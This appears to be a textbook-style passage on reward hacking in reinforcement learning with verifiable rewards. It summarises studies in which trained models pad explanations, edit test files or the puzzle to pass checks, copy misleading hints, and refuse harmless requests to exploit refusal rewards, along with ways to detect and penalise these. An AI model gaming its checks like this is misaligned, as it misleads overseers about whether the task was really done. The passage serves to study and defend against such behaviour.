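A shortcut is easiest to spot in the logs when it exploits a check that works correctly but requires too little. The Lua program that prints "0" runs without an error but fails the outcome check, so the gap between the logged execution and outcome scores widens as the policy uses the shortcut more often.

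A *faulty check* accepts wrong outputs. If the outcome check is faulty, its logged score rises as the policy uses the shortcut more often, which looks like progress. For example, if a Countdown check tests only whether the expression equals the target, a policy that copies the target would appear to solve every puzzle.

Whether a check is faulty depends on its role. Running without an error is a sound basis for the execution reward, but it would be a very poor basis for the final-answer reward.

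Researchers need a second, better measure of task performance to detect a faulty outcome check. They can then compare the *trained reward*, which updates the policy, with the *true reward*, which they use only for monitoring.

### Seven ways to spoil an exact check

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task for *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* in which a program can compute the true reward exactly. A rulebook allows or blocks tool calls based on ten features, such as the user's role and the target domain. The model receives the rulebook, a call and the decision, then explains the decision in two to four sentences.

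There are 124,416 possible combinations of features, few enough for a program to check them all. It can therefore find every *minimal sufficient reason*, a set of features that fixes the decision on its own and contains nothing unnecessary. If $P$ is the share of the cited features that appear in any such reason, and $R$ is the largest share of one reason that the explanation covers, the true reward is

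$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. An explanation that cites three relevant features and five irrelevant ones has $P = 0.375$ and, if it covers a whole reason, $R = 1$. It scores 0.55.

The team then introduced one fault at a time:

- **Decision only:** the check ignores the reasons and looks only for the right decision.
- **Sufficiency:** the check asks whether the cited features are enough to fix the decision, and ignores extra ones.
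- **Recall only:** the check uses $R$ without $P$.
- **Random errors:** the check misreads whether the explanation cites each feature, with a fixed probability.
- **Merged features:** the check can't distinguish certain related features.
- **Missing rule:** the check uses a rulebook with one rule deleted.
- **Model judge:** a language model, instead of fixed code, decides which features the explanation cites.

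They trained Qwen3-4B for 150 steps against each check, with groups of eight rollouts. Before this training, the model's true reward was 0.731 on 96 test cases from rulebooks it had never seen. Where the table gives two numbers, they come from two runs.

| Check used in training | True reward afterwards | Steps with no signal |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Missing rule | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
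| Model judge | 0.865 | 26 |
| Merged features | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 |
| Random errors, 5% | 0.821 | 0 |
| Random errors, 15% | 0.678, 0.648 | 0, 0 |
| Random errors, 30% | 0.641 | 0 |
| Decision only | 0.714 | 137 |
| Recall only | 0.692 | 75 |
| Sufficiency | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |

The first of the two models scored 0.940 on the sufficiency check on the test cases, while its true reward had fallen to 0.667. The policy had learned to cite more features, with the average rising from 6.0 to 7.5 in that run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. Its explanations also became slightly shorter, so tracking response length would not have revealed the padding.

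The decision-only check failed in a different way. Almost every rollout stated the right decision, so most groups provided no training signal. The trained reward was 1.000, but the policy learned almost nothing about reasons.

Even a large error in the trained reward can be harmless. In one run with a missing rule, the trained reward ended at 0.458, while the true reward was 0.840. The check scored most explanations too low but still ranked them in nearly the right order, and GRPO relies mainly on that order when it compares rollouts.

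#### Testing the check before training

This suggests a test that needs no training. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote accurate, padded and incomplete explanations and measured how often each check selected the worse of two, which they call the selection error. It was 0.504 (about chance) for the decision-only check, 0.208 for sufficiency, and at most 0.042 for a missing rule.

For the first set of runs, they fitted the loss of true reward, compared with exact training, to

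$$\text{loss} \approx \beta\,s\,u$$

where $s$ is the selection error on the training rulebooks and $u$ is the share of steps that gave any signal. The slope $\beta$ was 1.81 for checks that score too high on average and 0.77 for checks that score too low. The team chose this formula after seeing the results, though, and a second set of runs gave much smaller slopes, 0.565 and 0.175.

The size of the damage didn't replicate either. In the original runs, the sufficiency check reduced performance by an average of 0.218 relative to exact training. Ten further runs with new training code and two different models all showed a reduction, but only of 0.017 to 0.096. The reduction exceeded two standard errors in seven of these runs. Differences in the number of trained parameters and in numerical precision didn't explain why the reductions were smaller than in the original runs. The replications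 therefore support the direction of the effect more than any estimate of its size.

### Passing the tests without solving the puzzle

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) turns Countdown into a small programming task. The model receives one file with the puzzle and another with the tests, and it can edit both. It is trained on a reward for passing the tests, plus a basic format term. The true reward depends on whether the expression solves the original puzzle. A response counts as cheating if it passes the tests without solving the original puzzle.

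When the team applied GRPO directly to eight models, two learned to take a shortcut and the other six improved at the real task. A faulty check therefore doesn't always lead to a shortcut. The policy also has to try the shortcut often enough for the reward to reinforce it.

Earlier fine-tuning made those attempts more common. The team collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes tampered with the task when it couldn't find an answer. They kept the 15,599 solutions that passed the tests, a common way to filter training data. The filter used the same faulty check, so about 1.2% of the remaining examples were cheats.

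After fine-tuning on these examples, the models that had resisted cheating still almost never cheated. Reinforcement learning then sharply raised the cheating rate in some of them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 96.3% when it always chose its most likely token, and 85.0% with ordinary sampling. Llama 3.1-8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

Each model also cheated mostly in one way. Nearly all of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating responses interfered with the tests, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat without the fine-tuning, changed the puzzle. Reading a sample of outputs would have exposed either method, even though the test results looked excellent.

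Removing the cheats from the fine-tuning data kept the cheating rate near zero during reinforcement learning, and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any remedy the team tried. Penalising cheats during training also worked, and larger penalties worked better. In this task, a penalty doesn't require the true reward, because every cheat involves editing something the model should leave alone, and comparing the files reveals the edit.

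### More accepted errors, or fewer correct answers?

Cheating can spread while a policy is still improving. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, separate a growing share of wrong answers among the accepted ones from an actual fall in correctness. Let $p$ be the probability that the check accepts a response, and let $q$ be the share of accepted responses that are wrong. If the check never rejects a correct response, the probability of a correct one is

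$$g = p\,(1-q)$$

In this invented training run, $q$ rises throughout, but correctness falls only in the second half:

| | Accepted, $p$ | Wrong among accepted, $q$ | Correct, $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 10% | 36% |
| Middle | 80% | 30% | 56% |
| End | 90% | 50% | 45% |

The rate of change of $g$ is

$$\frac{dg}{dt} = (1-q)\frac{dp}{dt} - p\,\frac{dq}{dt}$$

The first term is the gain from passing the check more often, and the second is the loss from shifting towards wrong answers that pass. Correctness falls when the second term is larger.

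Moya and colleagues also derive when the wrong share grows. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the directions in parameter space that most increase the log-probability of correct, wrongly accepted and rejected responses. Under exact, very small updates, $q$ rises when

$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

The first term is positive when learning to prefer correct answers over rejected ones also makes accepted errors more likely relative to correct answers. The second term is never negative and grows with $q$, so accepted errors can reinforce their own growth unless the first term is negative enough to prevent it.

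In a simulation, the effect of training depended on how many accepted responses were wrong at the start. When 10% were wrong, correctness and trained reward both rose. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. Khalifa and colleagues saw a similar range of outcomes in Countdown-Code. The true reward of some models levelled off as they learned to cheat, while other models stopped producing correct solutions they had produced before.

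Moya and colleagues also trained a language model with half a billion parameters to replace digits according to given rules. The check covered only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that had those two digits right but the beginning wrong, and the model had already learned from examples that copied the hint. After 20 rounds of GRPO, 99.4% of responses passed the check, but only 2.2% were correct. The case is extreme by design, since both the hint and the examples made the shortcut easy to find.

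### When another check helps

If a reward accepts bad outputs, adding a check seems an obvious remedy. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on models that see an image and a question and must decide whether to answer or refuse. They compared three rewards:

- **Refusal only** scores whether the model answers or refuses, given a label for how risky the request is.
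- **With answer check** also rewards words shared with a reference answer.
- **With keyword evidence** also rewards naming things on a list of the image's contents, and penalises words found in neither the list nor the reference.

A much larger vision-language model then judged how often each trained model exploited its reward, for example by refusing a harmless request or giving a generic answer:

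| Model size | Refusal only | With answer check | With keyword evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

The answer check lowered the rate at every size. Part of this drop may be because the team also reduced the scores for refusing and answering relative to the new term. The keyword check then raised the rate by 2 to 3 points at every size. Each increase is only 7 to 11 of the 320 test cases, but chance is a less likely explanation because the rate rose in all four models.

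Yao and colleagues blame the reward for naming objects, which a model can earn without using the image to answer the question. The penalty for words on neither list could matter as much. A response loses 0.8 points if half of its content words are unlisted, even if they are accurate, but gains only about 0.4 for naming 5 of 19 listed items. The keyword check therefore also discourages correct answers that use unexpected words.

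In a different task, answering questions about charts, Yao and colleagues replaced the keyword check with a large model that judged whether the response's claims matched the image. Adding this judge lowered the exploitation rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that whether an added check helps depends on how reliable it is. This is plausible, but the task changed along with the check. The same model also acted as the judge in training and measured the final rate, so some of the improvement may reflect the policy learning what that judge accepts.

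The team's average quality scores also hide many failures. The 32-billion-parameter model trained with the answer check scored on average 0.22 points higher on a ten-point scale than its version before reinforcement learning, yet 26.4% of its individual responses got worse. Comparing the two versions' answers to the same prompts can reveal these declines.

### When there is no exact check

All of these diagnoses depend on a better measure than the trained reward. Without one, more detailed logs may not help. Moya and colleagues prove that if two definitions of correctness differ only on outputs that the check accepts, they produce identical training records, even when the records include every output, score, probability and gradient. An alarm based on the record alone will therefore go off just as often when all accepted outputs are correct as when some are wrong.

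People who read the outputs can do better because they have knowledge that the proof excludes. Moya and colleagues use such knowledge in a correction that makes known accepted errors less likely without slowing the growth in acceptance. In the digit task, labelling a quarter of the accepted responses as right or wrong was enough to reach 95.2% correctness. But those labels were exact, and the guarantee holds only if the labels cover every accepted error the policy produces, including any new kind that appears after the labelling ends.

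Small samples can also miss errors that training later amplifies. If 1.2% of examples are cheats, as in the fine-tuning data for Countdown-Code, a random sample of 100 has about a 30% chance of containing none.

For many tasks, the labels that separate cheats from honest mistakes are uncertain. When Khalifa and colleagues tested whether cheating carried over to ordinary programming problems, they used a language model to tell the two apart. Its agreement with human labels ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

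A measure that combines several qualities can hide a shortcut even if it is exact. Arunkumar and colleagues tested their models on five real access policies, where a larger share of the features matter to the decision. The model that had learned to pad its explanations got the highest $F_1$, 0.779, although the differences were within the margin of error. Its recall of 0.965 made up for its precision of 0.702. Only the separate precision and recall scores showed that it was still citing nearly everything.
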